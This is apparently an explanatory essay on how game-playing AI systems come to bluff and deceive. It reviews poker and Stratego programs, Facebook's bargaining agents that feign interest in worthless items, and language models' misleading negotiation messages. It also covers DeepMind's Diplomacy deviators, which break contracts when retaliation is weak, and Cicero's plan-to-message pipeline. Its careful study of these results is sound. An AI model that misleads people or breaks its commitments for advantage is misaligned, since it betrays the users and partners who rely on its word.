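In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four professionals who specialised in this form of poker. The professionals shared a $200,000 prize pool, with larger shares for those who did better against the program. To reduce the role of luck, the organisers put the professionals in pairs and gave Libratus, against one member, the cards that the other member had been dealt. Libratus won by 0.147 big blinds per hand, or about $14.70 in chips, and finished ahead of each professional. If the hands are treated as independent, the probability of such a result by luck is about 0.0002.

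The conditions favoured the humans. Every evening both sides received the day's hand histories, including cards that the opponent had folded. The professionals spent hours a day analysing them with software and outside helpers, and coordinated their attempts to find weaknesses. They could also treat hesitation as a clue, so Libratus had to keep its thinking time independent of its cards. A program that bluffed far too often or too rarely would have been easy to exploit, so the result is fairly strong, though indirect, evidence about bluffing.

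### The overnight repairs

Libratus used the professionals' bets to select which parts of its strategy to change during the match, so describing it as free of human data needs qualification.

The blueprint covered only certain bet sizes. If a professional opened with a size in between, Libratus rounded it to a nearby one and responded to that, which left a small error the humans could exploit. Each night it chose three of the first-round bet sizes that the humans had used most and that were furthest from any in the blueprint. It computed a strategy for responding to each and added the strategies that were ready by morning.

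Libratus used the professionals' moves to choose which gaps in its strategy to repair, but it computed the repairs, including any bluffs, from the game's payoffs. It didn't train to copy the professionals' decisions. Brown and Sandholm state that the repairs made no use of the humans' cards, and without those Libratus couldn't have known which of their bets were bluffs.

Some of the repairs adapted Libratus slightly more to these particular opponents, though without imitating them. Normally, the new calculation included a standard bet size alongside the new one, to avoid assuming that the opponent always used the new size. Sometimes Libratus left the standard size out, which Brown and Sandholm concede could be seen as exploiting the opponent. In those cases, it used the result only if the opponent chose the new size most of the time.

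Libratus's menu of bet sizes didn't come from human play either. Brown and Sandholm chose most of the sizes after looking at what earlier poker programs had bet, and an optimisation algorithm picked some of the early ones. They explain the program's bluffing without reference to human habits, calling bluffing "a necessary feature in any competitive poker strategy" and adding that bluffing all the time would be a bad strategy.

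### DeepStack and Pluribus

DeepStack relied on search even more than Libratus did. It calculated a response to every bet as it came, with no stored strategy for the early rounds. In the first two rounds, where it couldn't calculate to the end of the hand, a neural network estimated what the remaining play would be worth. DeepStack beat professionals in an online experiment. Brown and Sandholm, who built Libratus, point out that these players didn't specialise in two-player no-limit poker and that DeepStack had never been shown to beat the leading programs.

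Pluribus extended the approach to six players. Brown and Sandholm (2019) started it from random play and gave it no games by humans or earlier programs. They computed its blueprint on one 64-core server for about $144, by their estimate. In a match, Pluribus uses the blueprint for the first betting round and searches in later rounds, or in the first round if an opponent's bet is far from any size in the blueprint.

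To handle bluffing in its search, Pluribus first calculates how likely it would have been to reach the current situation with each hand it could be holding. It then computes a strategy for all those hands together before acting on the one it has. In the ace-and-queen game, a program like this holding a queen would also work out what it would do with an ace, because the right number of bluffs depends on how many strong hands it would play the same way.

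Pluribus can't search to the end of every hand, so it also has to estimate how play will continue. It lets each simulated player choose among four strategies for the rest of the hand: the blueprint, and three versions of it that fold more, call more or raise more. If Pluribus bluffed too much, the simulated opponents could call more often and make those bluffs less profitable, so the search favors a more balanced strategy.

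Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus in two formats. In the first, it played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals, drawn each day from a group of 13. After a statistical correction for luck, it won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25. If it had no real advantage, the probability of doing that well was 0.028 on a one-sided test. In the second format, Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus and lost an average of 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 15. Facebook AI (2019) added a third player, Linus Loeliger, whose loss of 5 thousandths was well within the margin of error. The evidence that Pluribus beats top professionals is good, but weaker than the evidence for Libratus.

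There is no proof that regret minimization reaches an equilibrium in six-player poker. Pluribus uses the same kind of calculation as Libratus, and its bluffing rate works well in practice, but it may not be the equilibrium rate.

Facebook AI gives the same reason for Pluribus's bluffing as Brown and Sandholm gave for Libratus's: "bluffing occasionally can be effective, but always bluffing would be too predictable". Pluribus plays a fixed strategy, so it doesn't learn this by watching the people at its table. It has no information about who they are and doesn't adapt to their habits.

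Pluribus also plays differently from people in ways that imitation wouldn't explain. Poker players traditionally consider it a mistake to open the betting in a round after ending the previous round with a call, but Pluribus does this far more often than professionals do. Michael Gagliano, one of its opponents, said there were "several plays that humans simply are not making at all", especially in the size of its bets. Pluribus's play does match the conventional view that most players shouldn't enter a hand by merely matching the big blind. But it tried entering hands that way early in its self-play and gradually stopped, so the match with human practice doesn't prove that it copied people.

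### A reward learner against a regret minimizer

The poker champions all used some form of regret minimization. Začiragić and colleagues at Leiden University tested whether ordinary reward learning also leads to bluffing by having a program that used it play a regret-minimizing program at Leduc Hold'em, a miniature poker game. Each player gets one private card, and after a round of betting, a single public card appears and a second round begins. A private card that pairs with the public one beats any unpaired card. Otherwise the higher card wins. Researchers usually play Leduc with six cards, but the Leiden group used a full deck of 52. Raises were fixed at two chips in the first round and four in the second.

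The reward learner was a deep Q-network, or DQN. Its neural network estimates what each available action will eventually earn, and the program takes the action with the highest estimate. During training, it chose all of its actions at random at first and 5% of them later. A program that always takes the highest estimate can't bluff one third of the time when it holds a queen, because it always does the same thing in the same situation. In a game with 52 different cards, however, it can get a similar effect by raising with some weak cards and not others.

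The other program used counterfactual regret minimization (CFR). CFR normally plays both sides itself, but here it treated DQN's current behaviour as the opponent. Before each training game, CFR made ten passes through the possible hands, and after the game DQN updated its network. The two programs trained this way for 100,000 games, then played another 100,000 with learning switched off.

The Leiden group identified bluffs in two ways. The first counted any raise with an unpaired nine or lower as an attempted bluff. The second used a statistical approximation of their formal definition of bluffing, comparing each hand with the hands usually held when making the same raise. They counted a bluff as successful if the opponent folded immediately.

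CFR attempted more bluffs than DQN under both methods. By the threshold method, 36% of CFR's bluffs and 34% of DQN's succeeded. By the statistical method, 37% of CFR's and 39% of DQN's did. Začiragić and colleagues describe DQN as bluffing more conservatively but more successfully. Only the statistical method supports the claim about success, and only by two percentage points. In their abstract, they describe the success rates as roughly the same, which is the safer reading.

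A bluff's success also depends on the other player, so DQN's success rate measures how often CFR folds to its bluffs, and vice versa. Both programs usually called a suspected bluff before the public card appeared and folded more often afterwards, so it isn't surprising that their bluffs succeeded at similar rates.

Under the threshold method, CFR attempted bluffs most often with sevens, eights and nines, and DQN with cards from three to six. But before the public card appears, a nine outranks 28 of the 51 cards the opponent might hold, so the threshold method may count a reasonable bet on being ahead as a bluff. Some of CFR's "bluffs" are probably bets of this kind. They can't explain all of CFR's lead over DQN, because CFR also led under the statistical method, where it attempted bluffs most often with fives, sixes and sevens.

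Začiragić and colleagues suggest that CFR bluffed more because an equilibrium strategy has to stay unpredictable, while DQN bluffed only when its estimates favoured bluffing. This is plausible but hard to establish from how often each bluffed, since equilibrium strategies in Kuhn's game bluff at many different rates. CFR also hadn't reached an equilibrium in this experiment. The researchers acknowledge that it had too little training, and its win rate was still fluctuating. The proof that CFR converges to an equilibrium also assumes that both sides minimize regret, which DQN doesn't do.

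An earlier version of the experiment had the opposite result. Začiragić's bachelor's thesis, *Bluffing tendencies in Leduc Hold'em* (2025), reported that DQN bluffed much more than CFR.

| | Thesis | Later paper |
|---|---|---|
| Deck | 6 cards | 52 cards |
| Training games | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| What counts as a bluff | Raising with an unpaired jack or queen | Raising with an unpaired nine or lower, or by the statistical method |
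| Which program bluffed more | DQN | CFR |

Any of the changes in deck, training or definition could have reversed the result. The thesis figures are also inconsistent. They show DQN making roughly 44,000 bluffs but record only about 19,000 replies from CFR, although every raise should have received a reply. Začiragić acknowledges that the rule for detecting bluffs may have picked up noise.

In the thesis, Začiragić tried several settings for DQN and kept the one whose win rate came closest to CFR's. The later paper used the same network size and learning rate, and it attributes the similar success of the two programs' bluffs to their similar skill. If so, the bluffs' similar success may come partly from choosing evenly matched players.

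The group concludes that bluffing is "an essential aspect of the game, not of the algorithm". The experiment supports the weaker claim that two quite different training methods, both without human games, led to raises with weak cards that often made the opponent fold. How much each method encourages bluffing remains unclear. A player that raises at random would be a useful addition, because the threshold would also count many of its raises as bluffs, showing how many to expect without any strategy. Leduc is also a tiny game, and neither detector recorded why a program raised.

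### Stratego with and without search

*Stratego* has far more hidden information than poker. A player in two-player Texas hold'em can be dealt any of 1,326 pairs of cards, while *Stratego*'s pieces can start in more than 10^33 configurations. DeepNash, the agent that chased an enemy piece with a low-ranking scout, learned from rewards in self-play and chose its moves directly from its trained network, without search. It had no human games to copy, and it didn't simulate its opponent's reaction when it made the scout look dangerous. Training had made such moves more likely because they tended to lead to wins. This single example shows that a network can bluff without planning during play, though not how often DeepNash does so.

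*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ataraxos, a later program that also starts with self-play and no human games, but adds search. With hidden information, reward learning can cycle between too much bluffing and too little, much as regret minimization did at first in the ace-and-queen game. Ataraxos damps these cycles with regularization, a penalty that restrains how its policy develops. Both the penalty and the updates start large and shrink during training.

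Ataraxos then searches before each move:

1. A second network, trained on the program's own games, proposes likely identities for the opponent's hidden pieces.
2. For each proposal, the program plays out its candidate moves and estimates how well they do.
3. It adjusts its policy for this one decision, as if the estimates had come from another round of training.
4. It picks a move from the adjusted policy.

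Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, whom Sokota and colleagues describe as the most decorated *Stratego* player of all time. It won 15, lost one and drew four. Niemeijer knew that the program wouldn't adapt to him and had time between games to look for weaknesses. Visitors to the 2025 world championship then won two of 40 demonstration games against it.

Sokota and colleagues also trained a version of Ataraxos for *Barrage Stratego*, which has eight pieces a side instead of 40. They say that playing it well takes more "risk taking, bluffing, and sandbagging" than the standard game. (Sandbagging means hiding strength, which the DeepNash researchers called negative bluffing.) The program won all four of its 50-game series against three two-time world champions. It therefore probably bluffs well, but the scores don't show how often it bluffs or whether search changes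 the rate.

The comparison with DeepNash can't settle that either, because Ataraxos differs in its training method as well as its use of search. But DeepNash does show that a program can bluff without matching the best humans. Sokota and colleagues write that top humans were still better than any *Stratego* program before Ataraxos, and DeepNash was already bluffing. Search may have helped Ataraxos play better, and perhaps time its bluffs better, but DeepNash bluffed without it. Even Ataraxos doesn't search when it arranges its pieces at the start. It takes the arrangement directly from a trained network, so any trap in the arrangement comes from training alone.

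A recent result in another game suggests that simple reward learning may be enough to cope with hidden information. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a network for an online strategy game in which players can't see everything their opponent does. It learned by plain self-play, with a reward based only on winning or losing. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the agent ranked first on the public two-player ladder in all ten weeks of its trial and beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18. The version that played best used a running average of the network's settings from training. Regret minimization similarly relies on its average strategy, though averaging a network's settings isn't the same as averaging its choices. These win records show skill under hidden information, but not whether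 that skill includes bluffing.

### Bluffs without statements

Hidden information and the right payoffs are enough to produce bluffing. For poker, this follows from the mathematics, and Libratus and Pluribus show that it holds against professionals in games too large to solve by hand. DeepNash and, less certainly, the Leiden DQN show that reward learning can also produce bluffing. None of these programs needed to learn from human liars. Search during play isn't necessary either, since DeepNash and both Leiden programs played without it, and Libratus used its stored strategy in the early rounds.

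The payoffs matter more than the training method. Sokota and colleagues used the techniques behind Ataraxos to train agents for *Hanabi*, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited clues. All the players share one score, so leaving a teammate with a false belief usually hurts the player who caused it. The agents set new records for every number of players from two to five. The same approach therefore produced experts at both a game full of bluffing and a cooperative one. The comparison is imperfect because the two games differ in much more than their payoffs, and *Hanabi*'s rules restrict what a clue can convey. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that self-play generally tends to produce deceivers.

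These agents' bluffing is also narrower than lying. They bet chips and move pieces, but they cannot promise not to attack or say that they hold an ace. Their records do not show whether the same training would lead an agent to make false statements if it could talk.

An agent can make balanced bluffs without planning a lie, which would require predicting how a listener will respond to particular words. Pluribus decides what to do with all its possible hands at once, and it bets some weak hands because its strong hands would otherwise earn less. It doesn't choose a victim or look for a claim that a particular person will believe. Ataraxos comes a little closer, since it estimates which pieces its opponent is hiding, but it doesn't estimate what the opponent believes.

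## Experiments that add reward or planning to a model of human behaviour

Researchers can see what reward learning or planning contributes by adding one component at a time to a model that only imitates people. Facebook ran such an experiment on bargaining in 2017 and reported that its agents had learned to deceive. In 2022, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, studied broken promises in *Diplomacy* by giving agents formal contracts instead of language.

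### Dividing books, hats and balls

For the Facebook experiment in *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) paired up workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each pair had to divide five to seven books, hats and balls. The workers could see what the objects were worth to them but not to their partner. The whole collection was worth 10 points to each worker. Every kind of object had value to at least one worker and some had value to both, so they couldn't both score 10. They typed messages until one of them marked the deal as done, and then each separately entered who got what. Both scored zero if their entries conflicted or if they gave up, which they could do after ten turns.

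The team collected 5,808 dialogues, about 80% of which ended in agreement. The workers had little reason to bargain hard, since they earned $0.15 per dialogue and only $0.05 more for a perfect score. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) found that this way of paying encourages people to finish quickly, because playing more games earns more than playing them well. People in a hurry are unlikely to spend two extra turns on a feint, so these dialogues may contain fewer feints than ordinary haggling.

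Lewis and colleagues compared four agents. One only imitated people, one added reward learning, one added a planning method called dialogue rollouts, and one added both.

The imitation agent was a small neural network. Given the number of objects and its own values for them, it learned to predict each word of the human dialogues and then the final split. It wrote fluently but gave in too easily. When it talked to a copy of itself, 76% of its messages appeared word for word in the training data. Because the network learned to predict both speakers' words, it could also simulate a human partner, and adding reward or planning depends on this ability.

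### How the two additions work

In reward learning, one copy of the network bargained with another copy that stayed fixed. After each dialogue, the algorithm compared the learner's score with a running average of earlier scores. It made the learner's words more likely if the score was above the average and less likely if it was below. Later words counted more, with the weight shrinking by 5% for each word back from the end. If the average is 6 and the learner scores 10, its last word gets a weight of 4, and a word 20 places earlier gets 4 × 0.95²⁰, or about 1.4.

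Every word the learner uses gets some credit for a good deal, whether or not it helped. A demand for worthless books could therefore become more common just because it happened to come before good deals. With enough practice these coincidences should average out, but the learner had only 4,086 simulated conversations.

Lewis and colleagues kept the partner fixed because the agents' language drifted away from English when both copies learned. For the same reason, they made one update on the human dialogues after every four reward updates. The updates on human dialogues pull the agent toward human behaviour, as the KL penalty does, but they work differently, so the formula for the odds of a lie doesn't apply exactly.

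Dialogue rollouts leave the network as it is and change how the agent picks a message:

1. The network drafts ten candidate messages.
2. For each candidate, it continues the conversation to the end five times, writing both sides.
3. The program works out how many points the agent would get from the likeliest split at the end of each simulated conversation. It multiplies the points by the network's probability for that split, because conflicting entries score zero.
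4. It averages the five results for each candidate and sends the candidate with the highest average.

The agent simulates 50 conversations before each message. It predicts only what somebody in the other person's position is likely to type next. It isn't given that person's values, and it keeps no separate record of what they believe.

### Better scores, fewer deals

Lewis and colleagues tested each agent against the imitation model and against Mechanical Turk workers, who had been told they were negotiating with other people. The table gives the agent's average score first and its partner's second. A failed negotiation counts as zero.

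| Agent | Score against the imitation model | Deals reached | Score against people | Deals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% |
| With reward learning | 7.1 to 4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% |
| With rollouts | 7.3 to 5.1 | 92.9% | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% |
| With both | 8.3 to 4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% |

Both additions helped a lot against the imitation model. Lewis and colleagues claim that they also beat imitation against people, but on overall score only the agent with rollouts alone did so. The agent with only reward learning scored lower than the imitation agent, and the combined agent scored very slightly lower. On completed deals alone, the combined agent did much better, averaging 8.0 points compared with 6.2 for imitation, but more than four in ten of its negotiations with people failed.

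The agents had trained or planned against an imitation model that gave in more easily than people do. They often repeated the same demand in different words, which worked better on the model than on people, who often preferred scoring nothing to giving in to a stubborn opponent. Adding reward or planning therefore favoured tactics that worked on the model, some of which backfired on people. Training could likewise make a deceptive trick common because it fools the model, even if it doesn't fool people.

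### The worthless books

The published example of deception comes from the combined agent. The items are four books, two hats and a ball. The agent values each hat at 5 points and everything else at zero. The human values each book at 1 point, each hat at 2 and the ball at 2.

The agent first offers the ball in exchange for everything else. The human refuses, saying that the ball won't give them anything. The agent replies that it needs the hats and the human can have the rest. The human accepts, so the agent scores 10 and the human 6.

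Lewis and colleagues interpret the opening as feigned interest in the books. They report "numerous cases" like this and conclude that their agents "learnt to deceive without any explicit human design".

The agent doesn't lie in this exchange. It asks for the books without claiming that they are worth anything to it, and it does need the hats. The only false statement is the human's, since the ball was worth 2 points to them. (They may have misread their values, or meant that the ball alone wasn't enough.)

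It's also unclear whether the opening offer helped the agent. Both offers were worth 10 points to the agent, but the opening offer was worth 2 to the human and the final one was worth 6. The trick is supposed to make the final offer look generous by comparison, and it may have done so, but the human might have accepted that offer even if the agent had made it first. An experimenter could test this by replacing the agent's opening offer with a request for the hats alone, over many games, and checking whether the agent's average score falls.

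In another published dialogue, the same agent doesn't use the trick. It values a book at 6, a hat at 4 and three balls at zero. It immediately offers the human all the balls, asks for the book and the hat, and again ends up with 10 points to the human's 6. Chen, Fang and colleagues propose that one mark of deception is that the signal recurs in similar situations, and here it didn't. Two dialogues can't show how often the agent uses the trick, especially when researchers picked them to illustrate different points.

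The demand for books also has a simpler possible explanation. An agent that has learned to start high might ask for nearly everything, whatever it values, and then give up the objects that are worthless to it when it has to concede something. The resulting dialogue would look just like feigned interest. The rules make this pattern especially likely to succeed. Anything worthless to the agent must be worth something to the other player, so the agent can make an attractive concession without working out what that player wants or believes. The other player may still get a false impression of the agent's values, so the behaviour could count as misleading. But Lewis and colleagues say that deceit requires "hypothesising the other agent's beliefs", and hard bargaining could create the false impression as a by-product, without that more sophisticated skill.

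### Did reward or planning produce it?

The main argument that reward or planning leads to deception is that people had supplied few examples of deception to copy. When Lewis and colleagues introduce rollouts, they say that the workers were "generally honest", so the imitation model would probably rate a deceptive message as unlikely, even though the message might earn a high reward. This is a sensible reason to expect planning to increase deception, but they offer it as an expectation and don't report how often the workers misled each other.

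If deceptive messages were rare, rollouts alone may not have found many. The team's sampling method squared the odds of one word against another, which made unlikely words even less likely. Suppose a message becomes deceptive at a single word, which people choose 4% of the time. The network would then choose that word less than 0.2% of the time, and a set of ten drafts would include it less than 2% of the time, compared with 34% under ordinary sampling. Reward learning would probably have had to make such messages more common before the planner could pick them. But if people often opened by asking for too much, the imitation model would have produced plenty of such openings for the planner to choose from.

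The four agents were well suited to testing this. The team could have counted how often each agent, and the people in the human dialogues, asked for worthless objects and later gave them up. They published scores for all four agents but no such counts. They attribute the "numerous cases" to "our models" without saying which models, and their example comes from the agent that had both reward learning and planning, so it can't show which was responsible or how much either added to what the imitation agent already did.

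*Be Selfish, But Wisely* (2023), a later study that reuses the training method, describes the imitation model as unable to take the strategic actions needed to negotiate well. This supports the view that the additions made the agents better bargainers, but it doesn't show how often the imitation model requested items that had no value to it.

The combined agent also sometimes began a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which may be better evidence. This habit frustrated the people it was talking to. In the dialogue about the three balls, the human asks for the book and offers everything else. The agent answers "Ok" and then again claims the book and the hat.

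Lewis and colleagues suggest that the habit comes from the human data, in which the negotiation was usually over once someone wrote "I agree" and the partner seldom haggled further. The simulated partner would therefore tend to accept whatever followed those words. A planner could pick such messages because it predicted good outcomes from them, and reward learning could make them more frequent because they led to deals. A model trained only to imitate people should mostly have used the phrase at the end of a negotiation, as people did.

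The habit isn't very deceptive, since the counter-offer contradicts the agreement within the same message, but it shows how an agent could learn to use a phrase for its effect on the listener instead of its meaning. This explanation is still a conjecture. Lewis and colleagues class the habit as a linguistic error, and a small network might also fail to keep a message consistent from start to finish. A count for the imitation agent would have helped here too.

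*When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?*, a paper on the ethics of negotiating chatbots, cites the study by Lewis and colleagues as evidence that dialogue agents "can learn deceptive and misleading behaviors from human negotiators", which suggests imitation. But it supports this with a quotation in which Lewis and colleagues say that their agents learned to deceive "simply by trying to achieve their goals", which suggests reward or planning. The ethics paper's own plan for training a chatbot fits the second description better. It notes that permissible lies may be too rare in human dialogues for a model to learn them well by imitation, and proposes using reinforcement learning to teach them.

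The evidence favours Lewis and colleagues' account over the ethics paper's, but less strongly than their wording suggests. Reward learning and rollouts clearly made the agents bargain harder. The combined agent's negotiations with people lasted 7.2 turns on average, compared with 5.3 for the imitation agent, and it got more out of the deals it closed. Asking for worthless objects and then conceding them is consistent with harder bargaining. The human dialogues taught the agents how to phrase such demands and may also have taught them the tactic, since the imitation agent could see its own values and copy what people with similar values asked for. Most likely, reward and planning together made an existing human tactic more common, but the published results don't show by how much.

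### The same game with language models

Liao and colleagues used the same game to study GPT-3.5, a much more capable language model from OpenAI. Two copies of the model played 500 games, and the researchers trained it further on the dialogues with above-average scores. They repeated this for up to ten rounds. Under the original rules, the model's average score rose from 0.4 to 5.8 against a copy of itself and from 0.8 to 4.9 against people.

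The researchers used GPT-4 to look for messages that misstated the player's values, proposed an impossible split or contradicted what the players had agreed. The share of such messages fell from 27% to 6%. The researchers checked 100 messages by hand and agreed with GPT-4 on 92% of them. They contrast this drop in lying with Lewis and colleagues' study, which they say found that self-play increased lying, although that study reported no rate of lying before or after self-play.

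The drop mostly reflects fewer mistakes. At the start, GPT-3.5 reached a deal with its copy in only 6.8% of games, and it often invented objects or changed its values partway through. With an average score of 0.4, any score of one point or more was above average, so the early rounds mainly rewarded the model for finishing a game coherently. It didn't learn to bargain much better. Its scores against people rose over the rounds only because it closed more deals, and they didn't improve among completed deals alone. GPT-4's check also didn't cover feigned interest, and asking for a worthless object doesn't contradict anything.

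Liao and colleagues also trained the model again on a cooperative version of the game, in which both players receive the sum of their scores, so neither gains by misleading the other. The share of inconsistent messages fell from 24% to 4%, almost the same drop as under the original rules. This suggests that most of the inconsistent messages were errors, since the two versions should have differed more if the messages had been a way of winning points.

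Another experiment repeated the Facebook one more closely by first training GPT-3.5 on 300 of the original human dialogues. Two rounds of self-play then raised the model's score against people from 4.8 to 5.7. The published figures for inconsistent messages are for the models that weren't first trained on those dialogues, so they can't show whether reward makes a model lie more than people do.

In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested eight language models on the same game without training them for it. They used another language model to estimate the listener's beliefs before and after the conversation and measured how much further from the truth those beliefs had moved. Of the five measures they compared, this one agreed best with human ratings of deception.

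They write that models trained to follow instructions often become more deceptive in this game, but their own results for Meta's Llama 3.1 models don't support that. The smaller model scored 0.33 before this training and 0.16 after it, and the larger one scored 0.31 both times. The researchers rescaled these scores to run from 0 to 1. The raw measure is negative when a conversation brings the listener closer to the truth. If the rescaling is linear, 0.5 means no change, and all eight models scored below that in this game.

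Prompting had clearer effects. Telling the models to deceive raised the measure, while telling them to maximise their own score lowered it. This is some evidence that telling a language model to win doesn't automatically make it misleading, at least in a game that most of these models played poorly. The experiment didn't test reward learning, because nobody had trained the models to win this game. Researchers tested reward learning on bargaining models in 2026.

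### Promises without language

In the bargaining experiments, one network produced both the tactics and the English, so it is hard to tell a decision to mislead from a habit of phrasing. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, avoided this problem by removing English. Their agents could only propose and accept contracts, each limiting what two players could do on the next turn.

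The researchers used two kinds of contract. In a peace contract, both players agree not to move into provinces the other occupies, not to enter or hold the other's supply centres, and not to help anyone else do so. In the more detailed kind, each player commits to an exact set of moves.

All the agents used the same two neural networks. One proposed moves, and the other estimated each player's chance of winning. DeepMind had trained both on human games and then improved them with reward learning. Kramár and colleagues did not train them further. The human games therefore influenced which moves the agents considered. But the networks were trained on a version of the game without messages, so their training included no examples of people making and breaking promises.

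An agent decided whether to propose peace by simulating the next turn with and without the contract and comparing its chances of winning. When negotiating exact moves, it looked for deals that maximised the product of the two players' gains, a rule known as the Nash bargaining solution. Under this rule, a deal that adds 3 percentage points to each player's chance of winning (3 × 3 = 9) beats one that adds 7 to one player's and 1 to the other's (7 × 1 = 7). When agents could agree on exact moves, those that negotiated this way and always kept their word won up to 2.49 times as often as silent agents. With peace contracts, they won up to 1.56 times as often.

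Kramár and colleagues then built agents that could break their contracts. A simple deviator negotiates like an honest agent but chooses its move as if it had never agreed to anything. *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022), a plain-language summary, describes these agents as having, in effect, "forgotten" the contract. A simple deviator can still comply with a contract by accident, if the contract allows the move it would have chosen anyway.

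A conditional deviator makes use of its partner's promise:

1. It samples moves that it could make, including some that break the contract.
2. It simulates the next turn for each move, assuming that its partner will keep the agreement.
3. It finds the best of these moves and, from a separate sample, the best move that honours all its contracts.
4. It breaks the contract if the forecast for doing so is better, however small the difference.

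For example, if keeping a peace contract gives it a 20% chance of winning and attacking the trusting neighbour gives it 21%, it attacks.

Both kinds of deviator beat honest agents, which always kept their contracts. Conditional deviators won two to three times as often as honest agents in experiments of 10,000 games each. All the agents used the same networks and negotiated in the same way, so the difference must come from the rule for choosing moves. This makes the comparison a much cleaner ablation than Facebook's.

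But the researchers wrote the rule that allowed the deviators to break their word, so the experiment doesn't show agents discovering betrayal for themselves. The honest agents couldn't break theirs, because the program removed any move that violated a contract. The experiment shows that a planner that is free to break a promise does so whenever its forecasts favour breaking it, and that this improves its results if all the other agents are trusting.

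The deviators also don't plan the betrayal when they make the promise. They judge each contract as if both sides will keep it, and check whether breaking it would be better only when they choose a move. Shi and colleagues define a false commitment as a promise the speaker doesn't intend to honour. That definition is hard to apply to an agent that hasn't decided to break a contract when it accepts it, but whose design makes a breach quite likely. Any agent that chooses its promises and its moves in separate steps could break its word in this way.

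### What punishment changes

Kramár and colleagues tried two defences against players who break contracts. One kind of agent makes no more deals with a player who has broken a contract with it for the rest of the game. The other, a sanctioning agent, retaliates by scoring each possible move as its own chance of winning minus the contract-breaker's. A move that leaves the agent with a 20% chance and the contract-breaker with 15% scores 5, while one that leaves them with 18% and 8% scores 10. The agent therefore prefers the second move, which lowers its own chance by two percentage points and the contract-breaker's by seven.

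Shunning reduced the conditional deviators' advantage and sometimes removed it. Sanctions worked better. When most players were sanctioning agents, the deviators won less often than those agents did.

The conditional deviator didn't become more honest in response. It looks only one turn ahead, and the network that estimates its chances had learned from games without contracts or sanctions. It therefore kept breaking agreements for tiny gains and provoked retaliation early in the game.

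The researchers therefore designed a third deviator that they could tune to the threat of punishment. This "learned deviator" keeps its contracts until the immediate gain from a breach is above one threshold and the other players' ability to retaliate is below another. After that it behaves like a conditional deviator. The researchers tried different pairs of thresholds against six sanctioning agents, with more than 40,000 games for each pair, and kept the pair that won most often.

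| | Peace contracts | Exact-move contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts honoured | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of the breach | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Extra wins compared with sanctioning agents | 1.7% | 1.0% |

Under the threat of punishment, the best deviator was almost always honest and gained very little from its rare betrayals. It won slightly more than half of the games in which it broke a contract, but the breach itself may not account for all of that success, because the agent waited for positions in which its rivals were poorly placed to retaliate.

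The sanctions may not last if the agents that impose them can also learn. Punishing a deviator puts the punisher at some disadvantage, so an agent could do better by leaving punishment to others. Sanctioning agents might also start breaking contracts themselves. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of sanctioning agents was close to an equilibrium but not quite stable. They suggest that repeated games against the same opponents, or a system for tracking reputations, might help.

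The learned deviator's timing resembles that of human *Diplomacy* players, who sometimes keep their promises for most of the game and then betray an ally at a decisive moment. Its thresholds came from win rates in games between programs, not from human play. Kramár and colleagues suggest that people and programs arrive at the same strategy because the game rewards betrayal when the victim can no longer respond effectively. Humanlike betrayal is therefore weak evidence on its own that an agent imitated people, since it may have learned the behaviour from the payoffs.

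## What the game records of Cicero show

Unlike DeepMind's agents, which broke contracts without using English, Cicero made its promises in ordinary chat. Meta introduced it in 2022, and the people it played with did not know that one of the players was a program. Its developers describe it as largely honest, while its critics call it an expert liar. Separate components choose Cicero's moves and write its messages, so we can ask which one could have produced a particular false statement.

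### From a plan to a message

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, built Cicero from the records of a website, webDiplomacy.net. The records cover 125,261 games, of which 40,408 include messages, almost 13 million in all. During each turn, Cicero repeats these steps:

1. An imitation model reads the board and the conversations and predicts what people in each position would do.
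2. A planner shifts those predictions toward moves that benefit the player making them, then picks a good response for Cicero.
3. Cicero hands the dialogue model an "intent", which consists of the moves it plans to make and the moves it would like the recipient to make.
4. The dialogue model drafts messages that fit the intent.
5. Filters throw out bad drafts, and Cicero sends one of the rest.
6. Cicero plans again every time it sends or receives a message. When the turn ends, it plays its latest plan.

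The dialogue model is a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, trained on internet text and then on the human games to predict the next message a player would send. When it writes to one player, it has access to Cicero's conversations with all the others.

The planner uses a version of piKL, the method that pulls planning toward human play. A network trained by reward learning in self-play, in games without messages, estimates how well each player is doing. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, say that they did not attempt reward learning with dialogue. Training therefore never rewarded a sentence for helping to win a game.

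Re-planning can turn a sincere offer into an attack within a single turn. In one demonstration, Cicero, playing France, offers England a truce. If England agrees and asks Cicero to withdraw its fleet, it does, and it starts moving its armies away from the coast. If England replies that it can't trust Cicero, Cicero attacks Edinburgh. If England asks Cicero to pull its armies out of Kiel and Holland as well, Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps the armies in place, because leaving would make it too vulnerable.

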